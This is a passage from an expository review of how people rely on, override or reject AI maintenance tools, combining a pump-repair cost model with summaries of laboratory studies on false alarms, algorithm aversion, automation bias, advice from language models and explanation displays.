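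Where no inspection is possible, a single limit replaces the bands. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who is not. For the pumps, *B* is the 28,000 euros that a needed repair saves and *H* is the 2,000 euros that a needless one wastes, so the limit is 1/15, or 6.7%.

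The limits depend on the pump and its costs. If an installed spare takes over when the pump stops, a failure might cost only 3,000 euros. Inspection then pays only when the chance of failure is above 30%, so the crew should ignore a 15% alert, even though the same alert would justify inspecting a pump whose failure costs more.

People may also put a pump in the wrong band because they misread the tool's accuracy. In a medical example from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer, but physicians often mistake the 80% for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. An engineer who made this mistake with a tool that catches 90% of failures would put every flagged pump above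 the 85% limit and repair it without checking it first.

People who know the probabilities may still choose a different threshold for acting than the one a calculation gives. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) found five studies on when to treat suspected tuberculosis. Calculations put the threshold at around 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat a patient whose probability of having the disease was below 20–50%. Clinicians may feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by not treating. They may also consider things the calculation leaves out, such as scarce resources, so the gap does not prove that the physicians were wrong. Maintenance staff might likewise feel more responsible for a pump they damaged than for one that broke down, but these studies did not cover maintenance.

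### When an override helps

Suppose the tool recommends a repair, no inspection is possible, and an engineer wants to override the recommendation and keep the pump running. If the pump is sound, the override saves 2,000 euros. If it is failing, the override costs 28,000. The override pays on average only if the expected gain from the cases where the tool was wrong exceeds the expected loss from those where it was right:

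(1 − *p*) × 2,000 > *p* × 28,000

This is true when *p* is below 6.7%, the same limit as before, so the engineer has to be right in more than 14 out of 15 overrides. An engineer who is right nine times out of ten loses money, saving 18,000 euros on the nine sound pumps and losing 28,000 on the tenth. Someone who overrode alerts at random would be right 85% of the time and lose an average of about 2,600 euros per override.

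To do better, the engineer needs information the tool lacks. For example, if the engineer knows that the pump is vibrating because an operator half closed a valve, the chance of failure might drop from 15% to 2%. Skipping the repair would then save 1,400 euros on average. But if a technician could inspect the pump after all, inspection would cost an average of 340 euros, compared with 600 for leaving the pump alone, so the engineer should respond to the alert with an inspection instead of a repair.

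Technicians can also override the tool by inspecting a machine it has not flagged. If a technician hears grinding from an unflagged pump, the noise only has to raise the probability that the pump is failing from 0.1% to more than 1.1% for an inspection to be worthwhile. A plant that judges its staff by how often they agree with the tool will discourage such inspections.

The condition does not tell a plant whether its staff's overrides meet it, which is what field experiments measure.

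### Judging reliance without hindsight

The usual definition of appropriate reliance depends on whether the advice turned out to be correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. But a sensible decision can turn out badly. If no inspection is possible, a crew should repair a pump with a 15% chance of failing. In 85% of such cases the pump was sound, and an analyst using this definition would count the repair as over-reliance.

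Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to contradictions. A person who does better with an AI adviser than alone, but worse than the AI alone, seems to rely on the AI too little. Yet in several experiments with this result, most of the lost performance came from people accepting the AI's wrong recommendations, which counts as relying on it too much.

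Their alternative compares a person's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They first record what the person would decide without the AI. The reliance level is the share of cases in which the person adopts the AI's recommendation, out of those where it differed from the person's initial decision. Cases where the two agreed can't be used to measure reliance, because the person would have made the same choice anyway.

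To illustrate the measure, suppose an engineer and a tool disagree about 100 pumps, and each correct final decision scores one point. The tool is right about 48 of the 60 pumps that are running steadily, but only 8 of the 40 that are starting up. The engineer is right whenever the tool is wrong.

1. The baseline is the better score of always following the tool (56) and always following the engineer (44), so it is 56.
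2. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker, who follows the tool for steady pumps (48 points) and the engineer during start-up (32 points). It is 80, and the appropriate reliance level is 60%.
3. The most that combining the two sources can add is 80 − 56 = 24 points.
4. The real engineer follows the tool in 70 cases, 50 steady and 20 during start-up, and scores 62.
5. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the tool in exactly 70 cases would choose all 60 steady ones and 10 during start-up, and would score 74.

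The engineer falls 18 points short of the benchmark. Guo and colleagues call the first part of this gap reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often or too rarely. It is 80 − 74 = 6 points, or 25% of the possible gain. The other 74 − 62 = 12 points, or 50% of the possible gain, are discrimination loss, which comes from failing to distinguish cases where the tool is better from those where the person is better.

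A manager who saw only that the engineer followed the tool too often might set a target of following it 60% of the time. If the engineer met the target by choosing at random which recommendations to follow, the reliance loss would disappear, but the expected score would drop to about 51, below that of always following the tool. Telling the engineer that the tool is unreliable during start-up would help more.

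Guo and colleagues applied the measure to data from three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and others, participants answered questions from an American law-school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The participants relied on the AI too much, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that following it every time beat the participants in every condition, and even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also using the participants' judgments. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether a person and an AI can do better together.

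In the third experiment, by Fogliato and others, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. So a change that brings people closer to the right amount of reliance does not necessarily help them choose the right cases in which to rely on the AI.

A later study, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), measured how much useful information people's decisions contained. In an experiment where the AI relied partly on signs such as a flickering face, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information that could have improved decisions. Unaided people's decisions contained about 15%. People who saw the AI's predictions used only part of the information in them, and their decisions contained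 about 30%.

The framework covers only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it does not fit a planner who would have waited 30 days to replace a bearing, is told to do it within 7, and settles on 12. It also needs the true answer for every case, which a plant rarely gets once the crew has replaced the bearing. The benchmark is also hard to estimate because, when every case is unique, an analyst can set it too high by crediting the ideal decision-maker with foresight nobody could have had. Guo and colleagues used such an upper estimate in their main analysis, though they report that a more cautious method supported their conclusions.

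### Where the assumptions break down

The pump model assumes the tool's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 15% of the pumps given a 15% chance of failing do fail. A tool can lose calibration when the plant changes. If the company buys better pumps and only 1 in 1,000 fails each month, the same tool still raises about 51 alerts, but fewer than 2% are true. Repairing every flagged pump now costs 104,700 euros, while ignoring the tool costs 30,000. Inspecting the flagged pumps costs about 20,000, so checking still pays, but a plant that had automated its repairs would be losing money.

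Some scores are not probabilities. Because failures are rare, developers often give them extra weight when training a model. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Dhande, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses this weighting in two of the eight models it compares, on simulated data in which 3.3% of machines fail. If such a model fits the data well, a score of 50% corresponds to a real failure probability of only about 3.3%, so a crew that read the score as a probability would badly overestimate the risk.

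Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the threshold formula fails if the same outcome is counted in both the probabilities and the costs. Suppose a tool gives a pump a 10% chance of seizing this month, and the expected loss is 3,000 euros, which justifies a repair costing 2,000. A planner might mistake the 10% for the chance that the bearing is worn and, knowing that only half of worn bearings seize, halve the expected loss to 1,500. This counts the same uncertainty twice, and the planner would wrongly leave the pump alone.

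Repairs can do harm, although the model assumes they never do. During the Second World War, the British scientist C. H. Waddington studied the maintenance of Coastal Command's bombers. According to a column from AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, unscheduled repairs rose sharply after each 50-hour service and then declined until the next one. STLE's *Sometimes less is better* quotes his explanation that scheduled maintenance was "doing positive harm by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs". If 5% of pump repairs introduced a fault that led to a failure, each repair would cost an extra 1,500 euros on average. Repairing every flagged pump would then cost 234,750 euros instead of 147,000, while inspecting first would cost 79,050. If the rate were about 9%, repairing every flagged pump would cost as much as ignoring the tool. An inspection that requires opening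 the pump also carries some of this risk, unlike a reading with a handheld meter.

Costs are seldom as well known as in the pump example. Dhande and colleagues, who work for the company Causify AI, use 25,000 dollars for a missed failure, 5,000 for a correctly predicted one and 500 for a false alarm. A correct prediction therefore saves 20,000 dollars, or 40 times the cost of a false alarm. That ratio matters for the decision, rather than the one they cite, which is that a missed failure costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. With their figures, acting on an alert pays when the probability of failure is above about 2.4%, compared with 6.7% for the pumps without inspection. Their false alarms are cheap because they cover only a wasted inspection or some parts, whereas a false alarm in the pump example costs as much as a full repair.

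The best threshold depends on the ratio of planned to emergency costs, as *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) illustrates with 1,000 hypothetical components. With enough data on past failures, a simple probability threshold can outperform more elaborate policies, but plants usually have little such data, so the cost of any threshold is very uncertain. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) uses a similar cost model and cautions that real costs also depend on when the first alarm comes and whether repeated alarms for the same fault add to them. The pump model counts an alert an hour before the bearing seizes as a success, but the crew may not have time to act on it.

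Assuming a fixed error rate for inspections is another simplification. A technician with a vibration meter can choose the reading at which to condemn a bearing, and should choose a lower one for a pump already strongly suspected of a fault. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that ignoring this flexibility in medical tests leads to too little testing.

The benefit of a second check depends on whether the two checkers make independent errors. Suppose inspectors wrongly dismiss 10% of true alerts, and a second inspector rechecks every dismissed pump, which costs an extra 15,120 euros. If the second inspector's errors are independent, both inspectors miss only 1% of true alerts, and the company gains 7,560 euros after paying for the rechecks. If both inspectors consult the same graph and make the same mistakes, the company loses the 15,120 euros.

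*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses the related mistake of treating an AI's advice as independent of what people already know when both draw on the same evidence. In the pump example, an alert is 18 times as likely for a failing pump as for a sound one, so it raises the probability of failure from 1% to 15%. An engineer who then sees the same vibration spike on a graph has learned nothing new, but counting it as a second, equally strong piece of evidence would raise the estimate to 77%. That is far above the 35% limit that applies when inspectors miss 10% of faults, so the engineer would order a repair without the inspection that the pump needs.

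In a model by Amin and colleagues, an AI adviser helps if the new information it provides improves decisions more than people's errors in using it worsen them. When the AI's information overlaps little with the person's, even a weak AI helps. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. When the overlap is high, the person does better without the AI's advice, until the AI becomes good enough to decide alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the best option in all three cases if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real workplaces, and a plant can influence how well its staff use AI through training.

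Finally, the model leaves out how easily the crew can undo an action. Suppose an automatic order for a bearing costs 50 euros to reverse if the pump is sound, and saves 1,000 euros of delay if it is failing. Ordering pays whenever the failure probability exceeds 4.8%, so the plant can safely automate the order for every 15% alert, even though a technician should inspect the pump before anyone opens it. When a failure could kill someone, however, savings across 1,000 pumps do not make up for a death. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, and a plant may reasonably inspect such a pump at any level of risk.

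## Laboratory experiments on why people follow or reject advice

A crew that applied the cost model to its 1,000 pumps would inspect the flagged ones and leave the rest alone. It would treat an alert and the absence of one as separate pieces of information. Joachim Meyer argued in 2004 that compliance (acting on an alert) should depend only on how often alerts are true, and reliance (not acting when there is no alert) only on how often silence is correct. In laboratory experiments, people often fail to separate the two. They also reject good advice and accept bad advice for reasons that the cost model leaves out.

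### False alarms and missed failures

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested Meyer's distinction on 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, each 30 seconds long, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key as quickly as possible.

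One group had no aid, and another had an aid that gave a spoken alert at every failure and at no other time. Two more groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these aids caught every failure but raised a false alarm in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect.

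| Aid | Share of alerts that were true | Time to report a failure (seconds) | Detection score (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| Always right | 100% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| Right 60% of the time, with false alarms | 56% | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| Right 60% of the time, with missed failures | 100% | 0.88 | 2.61 |

The detection score *d′* measures how well someone distinguishes failures from normal operation. Zero means guessing, and higher is better.

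Students whose aid raised false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. They agreed with 93% of the true alerts but took 1.69 seconds to respond to them, compared with 0.37 seconds for students whose aid missed some failures but raised no false alarms. They were probably checking the gauge first, which is sensible when 44% of alerts are false.

Students whose aid gave false alarms steered less accurately than the group with the perfect aid even before any alert came, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. They did not need to, because their aid never missed a failure and they could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. False alarms had reduced both compliance with alerts and reliance on silence, whereas missed failures reduced only reliance on silence. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alerts as fast as those with the perfect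 aid.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses, find the alarms annoying and conclude that the aid is generally bad. The constant alerts may also have interrupted the steering.

The groups had only eight students each, and the researchers excluded one of them. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, calculated effect sizes for the version of the experiment published in 2007. The aid with false alarms left students 2.2 to 2.4 standard deviations below those without an aid, a very large effect. For the aid with missed failures, the two estimates were −1.0 and +0.4, and neither was statistically significant.

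Each of the imperfect aids made only one kind of error, and a missed failure is easy to overlook. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, removed both complications. Sixty students at Ben-Gurion University looked for the digit 3 in blurred images shown for two seconds each. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the digit was there, or a green cue indicated that it was not. Cues of both colours were sometimes wrong, and students learned after each answer whether it was correct.

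When 95% of red cues were correct, students also relied on the green ones, but they stopped using the green cues when only 75% of red cues were correct, even though 90% of green cues were correct in both groups. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on responses to the red ones. Students could see every error, so the idea that false alarms are easier to notice doesn't explain these results, at least in its simple form. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm, so any sign that an aid is poor makes them stop relying on it when it gives no alarm.

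The students also gave the cues too little weight. In the groups with the more accurate cues, a student who always followed the cue would have scored a *d′* of 3.03 and been right about 92% of the time. The students averaged 2.39 at best, even though they had the image as well as the cue. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes a similar result with an aid that had a *d′* of 3 and also displayed its level of certainty. People combined their own judgement with the aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combine each other's.

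In another experiment, however, with aids that were between 55% and 100% reliable, missed failures also slightly reduced compliance. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, found that 125 participants who received feedback after every trial adjusted their responses to alerts and to silence independently. In a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Schuler also found that people check more when a tool is less accurate. This matters for maintenance because a technician can inspect a pump instead of just obeying or ignoring an alert.

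Researchers also disagree about whether false alarms or misses do more damage. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do, whereas *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a 2007 study of cockpit warnings about nearby aircraft, favoured a system with about four false alarms for every miss. The answer probably depends on how demanding the person's other task is and how easily they can check an alert.

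If false alarms do make a crew less willing to trust the tool when it gives no alert, they cost a plant more than the inspections they directly trigger. Suppose the crew comes to doubt the tool so much that it goes back to inspecting the roughly 940 pumps without an alert. This would cost about 282,000 euros a month and prevent one failure, saving 28,000 euros. A small number of these inspections is still worth keeping, because a crew that never checks those pumps will not find out when the tool begins to miss more failures.

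### Does an aid have to be right 70% of the time?

People did worse with Dixon's aids, which were right 60% of the time, than with no aid. The best-known estimate of how accurate an aid must be before it helps is 70%, from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 experiments between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. They usually scored a comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 otherwise. A straight line fitted to these scores crossed zero at 70% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to hurt performance than to help.

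Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2012 for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly because these lacked a direct comparison with unaided people, and added three. They also measured the size of each effect instead of whether it was significant. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

The threshold is even less certain than this wide interval suggests. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. An aid that was right 67% of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations in an artificial visual search, while aids that were right 64% of the time reduced it when people operated simulated drones. In the one experiment with certified air traffic controllers, an aid that was right 75% of the time gave a moderate benefit (0.49 standard deviations) and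 one that was right 67% of the time made almost no difference. Only two of the 12 experiments found that an aid did harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and without them the line would not have crossed zero.

The percentage also depends on which cases researchers count. Rein and colleagues wanted to evaluate software that warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close. The software's percentage was well above the threshold when they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged, and well below when they counted none of these pairs.

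The same thing happens with the pumps. The tool classifies 95% of the 1,000 pumps correctly. Without the healthy pumps that it correctly left unflagged, it classifies 9 of the remaining 59.5 correctly, or 15%. A manager could therefore use the 70% rule to approve this tool or to reject it. The cost calculation, which puts the tool's value at more than 230,000 euros a month if the crew inspects every flagged pump, is a much better guide. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relation between the share of alerts that are true and how much an aid helped, although that share would seem more relevant to staff behaviour than overall accuracy.

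### Why people reject a better forecaster

Alarm experiments test how people respond to a tool that is often wrong, while experiments on algorithm aversion test how they respond to one that is better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. One task was to predict business students' performance from their applications. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's.

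In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. According to the researchers, people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

Unlike a technician who ignores alerts because most are false, these participants chose a forecaster they had seen do worse. In a plant, the two kinds of rejection are hard to tell apart because technicians see every false alert but rarely learn how often people's hunches about a pump are wrong. Logging only the tool's errors biases the comparison further against the tool.

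Dietvorst and colleagues then looked for a way to reduce the aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) reports three studies in which participants earned money for accurate forecasts and could use either their own forecasts or an imperfect algorithm's. In one task, described in Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule*, they predicted a student's percentile rank. Participants chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. This held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes they could make, which suggests that participants wanted some control over the forecast, but not necessarily much.

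A plant could apply this by letting planners move a recommended repair date by a few days, which might make them more willing to use the tool. But the experiments don't show that the changes themselves improve decisions. Participants did better mainly because they used an algorithm more accurate than they were. Behavioral Scientist points out that if someone could systematically predict which cases the algorithm gets wrong, they could improve the algorithm instead. This argument is weaker in a plant, where an engineer may know about a half-closed valve that no sensor records.

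### Why other people prefer an algorithm's advice

People also readily use algorithms for many everyday tasks, such as finding a route or choosing a film. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that this conflicts with the idea that people are generally averse to algorithms. They ran six experiments in which people made numerical estimates, such as how popular a song would become, and then received advice. Lay people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, even though they couldn't see how the algorithm worked.

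The researchers measured this with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice, divided by how far they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a planner meant to replace a bearing in 30 days, the tool recommends 7, and the planner settles on 12, the weight the planner gave the advice is (12 − 30)/(7 − 30), or about 0.78. A weight of 0 means the planner ignored the advice, and 1 means the planner fully accepted it. Logg and colleagues also found that people generally gave advice less weight than they should have, so a person can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still use too little of it.

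Differences between the tasks can explain much of the apparent contradiction with Dietvorst's results. Logg's participants usually had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Dietvorst's effect appeared after people had watched an algorithm perform. Logg's participants also had a weaker preference for the algorithm when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

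Maintenance staff resemble the people who resisted the algorithm because they see the tool's false alarms, compare its advice with their own judgement, and have experience. Aversion is therefore probably the more likely reaction among technicians, though this is an inference from other tasks. A new planner who has never heard a failing bearing may well react more like Logg's lay people.

### When people accept wrong advice

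The two forms of automation bias are errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing a problem the tool didn't flag). A related term, complacency, means checking a tool too little, often because it has worked well so far. A crew that stops inspecting pumps that have no alerts may be complacent, or may have decided correctly that the checks cost too much. An observer can't tell which without knowing how much checking the situation justified.

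Dixon's experiment shows that the bias can affect how people respond to false alerts more than how they respond to missed failures. Students agreed with 35% of the false alerts from one aid, although they knew that it raised false alarms and they could check the gauge themselves. They overlooked only 5% of the failures that the other aid missed, because they knew that it missed failures and so watched the gauge.

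People are more vulnerable to errors they do not expect. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had participants diagnose faults in a simulated process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then gave either wrong advice or none. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more than missing advice did. This suggests that, for a maintenance planner, a plausible but mistaken diagnosis after months of good ones is more dangerous than an obvious software outage, because in an outage the planner at least knows to work out the fault without the software.

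In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias, much of it from aviation. They explained both as problems of attention. People check automation less when they have other tasks to do, and even when they look at the relevant reading, they may not pay enough attention to notice that it contradicts the tool. Experts were susceptible as well as novices. Practice alone did not remove complacency, and training and instructions did not reliably prevent automation bias. Teams made these errors as well as individuals, so adding a second person does not guarantee that they will be avoided.

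These findings weaken the case for several common safeguards. For example, a second signature on a repair order may catch very few errors if both signers saw the same recommendation. However, the review does not show that expertise is useless. An experienced technician who is prompted to look can recognise a wrong diagnosis that a novice might miss.

How often people abandon a correct decision because of a tool's wrong advice varies with the task. In an older medical study by Friedman and colleagues, clinicians using a computerised diagnostic system did so in 6% of cases. The system may also have corrected wrong decisions, so this figure alone does not show whether it was harmful overall. Similarly, a plant that counts only the cases in which a tool misled someone cannot tell whether the tool does more harm than good.

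### Advice from language models

Most of the older experiments used a tool that gave an alert, a number or one of a few answers. Some newer ones use large language models. Such a model might write a whole repair plan, and the planner could accept some steps, rewrite others and fail to notice that one is missing.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked participants to plan a work retreat, an office recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. In the first study, 200 people in the United States could ask for advice that GPT-4 had written. The researchers had removed one key step from each piece of advice. They warned participants that such systems can make mistakes and offered $10 for the most complete plan in each scenario.

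People asked for advice more often when they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. Those who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, probably because the advice was long, but they did not check it thoroughly and missed key information. Such errors of omission may be harder to spot in a long plan. A repair plan, for example, could omit the step of isolating a pump from its power supply.

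In the second study, researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or not. Because assignment was random, the advice probably caused the increase in confidence that recipients showed, both in the AI and in themselves. If the same happens in a plant, planners who use an assistant could become more confident in their plans without checking them any better.

The experiment confirms older findings that people weigh their confidence in a tool against their confidence in themselves. It also shows that using the tool changes both. The participants answered in early 2024, and newer models write better plans than GPT-4. A better model should leave out fewer steps, but people who have seen it succeed many times might be less likely to look for a missing step, which the experiment did not test.

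Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give reasons to expect more over-acceptance of advice from language models than from older tools. Language models write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, tend to agree with the user, and cannot reliably state how uncertain they are. People may therefore mistake polished writing for a sign of accuracy. The paper bases this argument on many separate findings and does not compare the two kinds of tool in an experiment.

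### How researchers measure reliance

An experiment's result can depend on how the researchers define reliance. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the tool's advice, including those the person would have made anyway. Switching excludes those cases by counting how often people change their first decision after seeing the advice, but it does not show whether the change was an improvement.

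Suppose two engineers each judge whether 100 pumps need repair, then see the tool's answer and decide again. Before seeing it, each engineer is correct on 70 pumps, and the tool is correct on 80. Each engineer disagrees with the tool on 30 pumps, and the tool is correct on 20 of these and the engineer on 10.

| Measure | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agree with the tool | 88 | 88 |
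| Decisions changed after seeing the advice | 18 | 18 |
| Own errors corrected by following the tool | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Own correct decisions kept when the tool was wrong | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 72 |

Agreement and switching are the same for both engineers, but A makes 8 more correct decisions. The engineers differ in the share of their own errors that they corrected and the share of their correct decisions that they kept. Researchers call these measures relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Schemmer and others introduced them in 2023. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, found that 10 used the first measure and 9 used the second.

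Both measures require a record of what the person would have decided without the tool. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants made a decision before they saw the advice. A plant's work-order system usually records only the final decision, which is enough to calculate agreement but not the more useful measures.

### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Asking engineers to rate their trust in the tool from 1 to 7 cannot replace a record of what they do, although a questionnaire is much cheaper than any of these measures and would spare the plant from recording first decisions.

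People can rate a tool as trustworthy because it usually agrees with them. Such a rating is a poor guide to what they will do when it disagrees, which is when reliance matters. Workload, time pressure and site rules also affect behaviour, whatever people think of the tool. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* concludes from its survey of experiments that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

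A single score also combines two behaviors, acting on the tool's alarms and assuming that all is well when it is silent. The score depends on when the questionnaire is given, too. Colombatto's participants became more confident in the AI after receiving its advice, so a rating collected after a month of use partly reflects that use.

Questionnaires can still help explain behaviour. If engineers rate the tool highly but reject most of its recommendations, a manager has reason to look for other obstacles, such as a shortage of crews.

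### How far the results apply to maintenance

In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, the participants were novices, often recruited and paid online, and many of the tasks were unrelated to their expertise. In seven experiments, the researchers only simulated the AI. Experts who have worked with the same equipment for years might know when to distrust a tool, or they might be too confident in their own judgement, as Logg's professional forecasters were.

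Failures are also far more common in the laboratory. Dixon's students saw 40 failures in 40 minutes. In the pump example, the tool raises 9 true alerts a month for the whole plant, so a technician who handles a tenth of them would need almost four years to see 40. Participants also learned immediately whether they had been right, but a crew that replaces a flagged bearing may never find out. Schuler's participants adjusted to the tool's accuracy because each trial gave them feedback, so a crew with rare and unclear feedback could take much longer to adjust, or never do so.

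The incentives in the laboratory also differ from those in a plant. A student who ignored a true alert lost a little money or some points. Maintenance engineers may follow more alerts because they fear being blamed for a breakdown, or fewer because they might have to explain a false alarm that stopped the production line to a manager with delivery targets. Experiments without these pressures cannot show which would be stronger in a particular plant.

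## Laboratory experiments on explanations and forced checks

People often accept a tool's mistaken advice because nothing on the screen shows that it is wrong. Designers have tried to prevent this by explaining the advice, displaying how confident the tool is, and making people commit to their own answer before they see the tool's. Most tests of these aids used tasks very different from maintenance, but a few used faults in hydraulic equipment.

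If a tool diagnoses a failing bearing in the cooling-water pump, the explanation might be that vibration contributed 60% to the diagnosis, temperature 30% and pressure 10%. Researchers call these shares feature weights, because a model's inputs are called features. An explanation could also be a decision rule, such as "if vibration is above 4 millimetres per second and the casing is above 70 degrees, the bearing is failing".

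Either kind of explanation helps staff tell good advice from bad only if it looks different when the tool is wrong. For example, a technician can easily reject a diagnosis that rests mainly on a sensor she knows is loose. But if the reasons look equally convincing for good and bad advice, they will persuade people to accept more of both.

### A maintenance experiment with four displays

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021) ran a direct test in maintenance, reported in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*. They recruited 24 chemical engineering students at the University of Toronto, ten of whom had worked in process operations. In each of 48 trials, a student judged whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, had a minor malfunction or had failed. The software always offered its own estimate. The trials took about four and a half hours over two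 days.

The researchers taught the students a company procedure for reaching the right answer. A student read the current values of five designated features from graphs, looked up in a table how probable each value made each state, averaged the probabilities for each state, and chose the state with the highest average. Students could therefore check the software by hand in every trial, whether or not they saw an explanation.

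The software was wrong in 8 of the 48 trials. In four of these it used a feature outside the designated five. In the other four it gave too much weight to a calculated measurement, such as cooling efficiency, that was very close to its threshold. Company policy gave such readings the least weight because they can be noisy.

Each student completed 12 trials with each of four displays, with two wrong estimates per display. The baseline display had a diagram of the system, the sensor graphs and the table of probabilities. The others added a graph of feature weights, a decision rule, or both. The researchers varied the order of the displays between students.

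The explanations could have helped students spot the errors, since a student looking at the weights could see that the software had used a forbidden feature. But the type of display had no significant effect on accuracy, correct use of the software, correct rejection, trust, workload, confidence or response time.

The table gives the odds of a correct response with each explanation, divided by the odds with the baseline display. A value of 1 means no difference, and a higher value favours the explanation.

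| Added to the baseline display | Correct estimate of the component's state | Accepted the software when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | 1.52 | 1.61 | 1.43 |
| Decision rule | 0.96 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| Both | 1.23 | 1.19 | 1.43 |

(The paper prints 0.17 in place of 1.19, but its own coefficient gives 1.19.)

Feature weights came close to significance on the first two measures, with *p*-values of 0.06 and 0.07 against the usual limit of 0.05. With three displays and several measures, however, two results this close to the limit could easily be due to chance.

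### How little two wrong estimates can reveal

This experiment produced too few decisions about wrong advice to conclude that explanations do not work. Each of the 24 students saw only two wrong estimates per display, so they made 48 decisions about wrong advice with each display, compared with 240 about correct advice.

The standard error in the paper implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 3.4 for the odds ratio comparing correct rejection with and without feature weights. If students rejected half of the wrong estimates with the baseline display, the results would be compatible with anything from a fall to 37% to a rise to 77% when they saw the weights. That range is too wide for a manager to decide whether to buy the display or ban it.

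Suppose feature weights really raised correct rejections from 50% to 65%. If each decision were independent, an experiment with 48 wrong estimates per display would detect this improvement only about a third of the time. It would need about 170 per display to detect it four times out of five. Researchers could reach that number by making the software wrong more often, but participants would then learn to distrust it, and the experiment would no longer resemble work with a tool that is usually right. Recruiting more people avoids that problem but costs more, especially when each session takes four and a half hours.

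The explanations may also have had little to add because students already had a reliable procedure for finding the answer, which engineers in a plant rarely have. To make the task manageable, the researchers also cut a model with 68 features to five per component and calculated the weights themselves. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues think students might have gained more from explanations without these restrictions. Students might also have gained less, since a model with 68 features is harder to follow.

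### "Why" and "why not"

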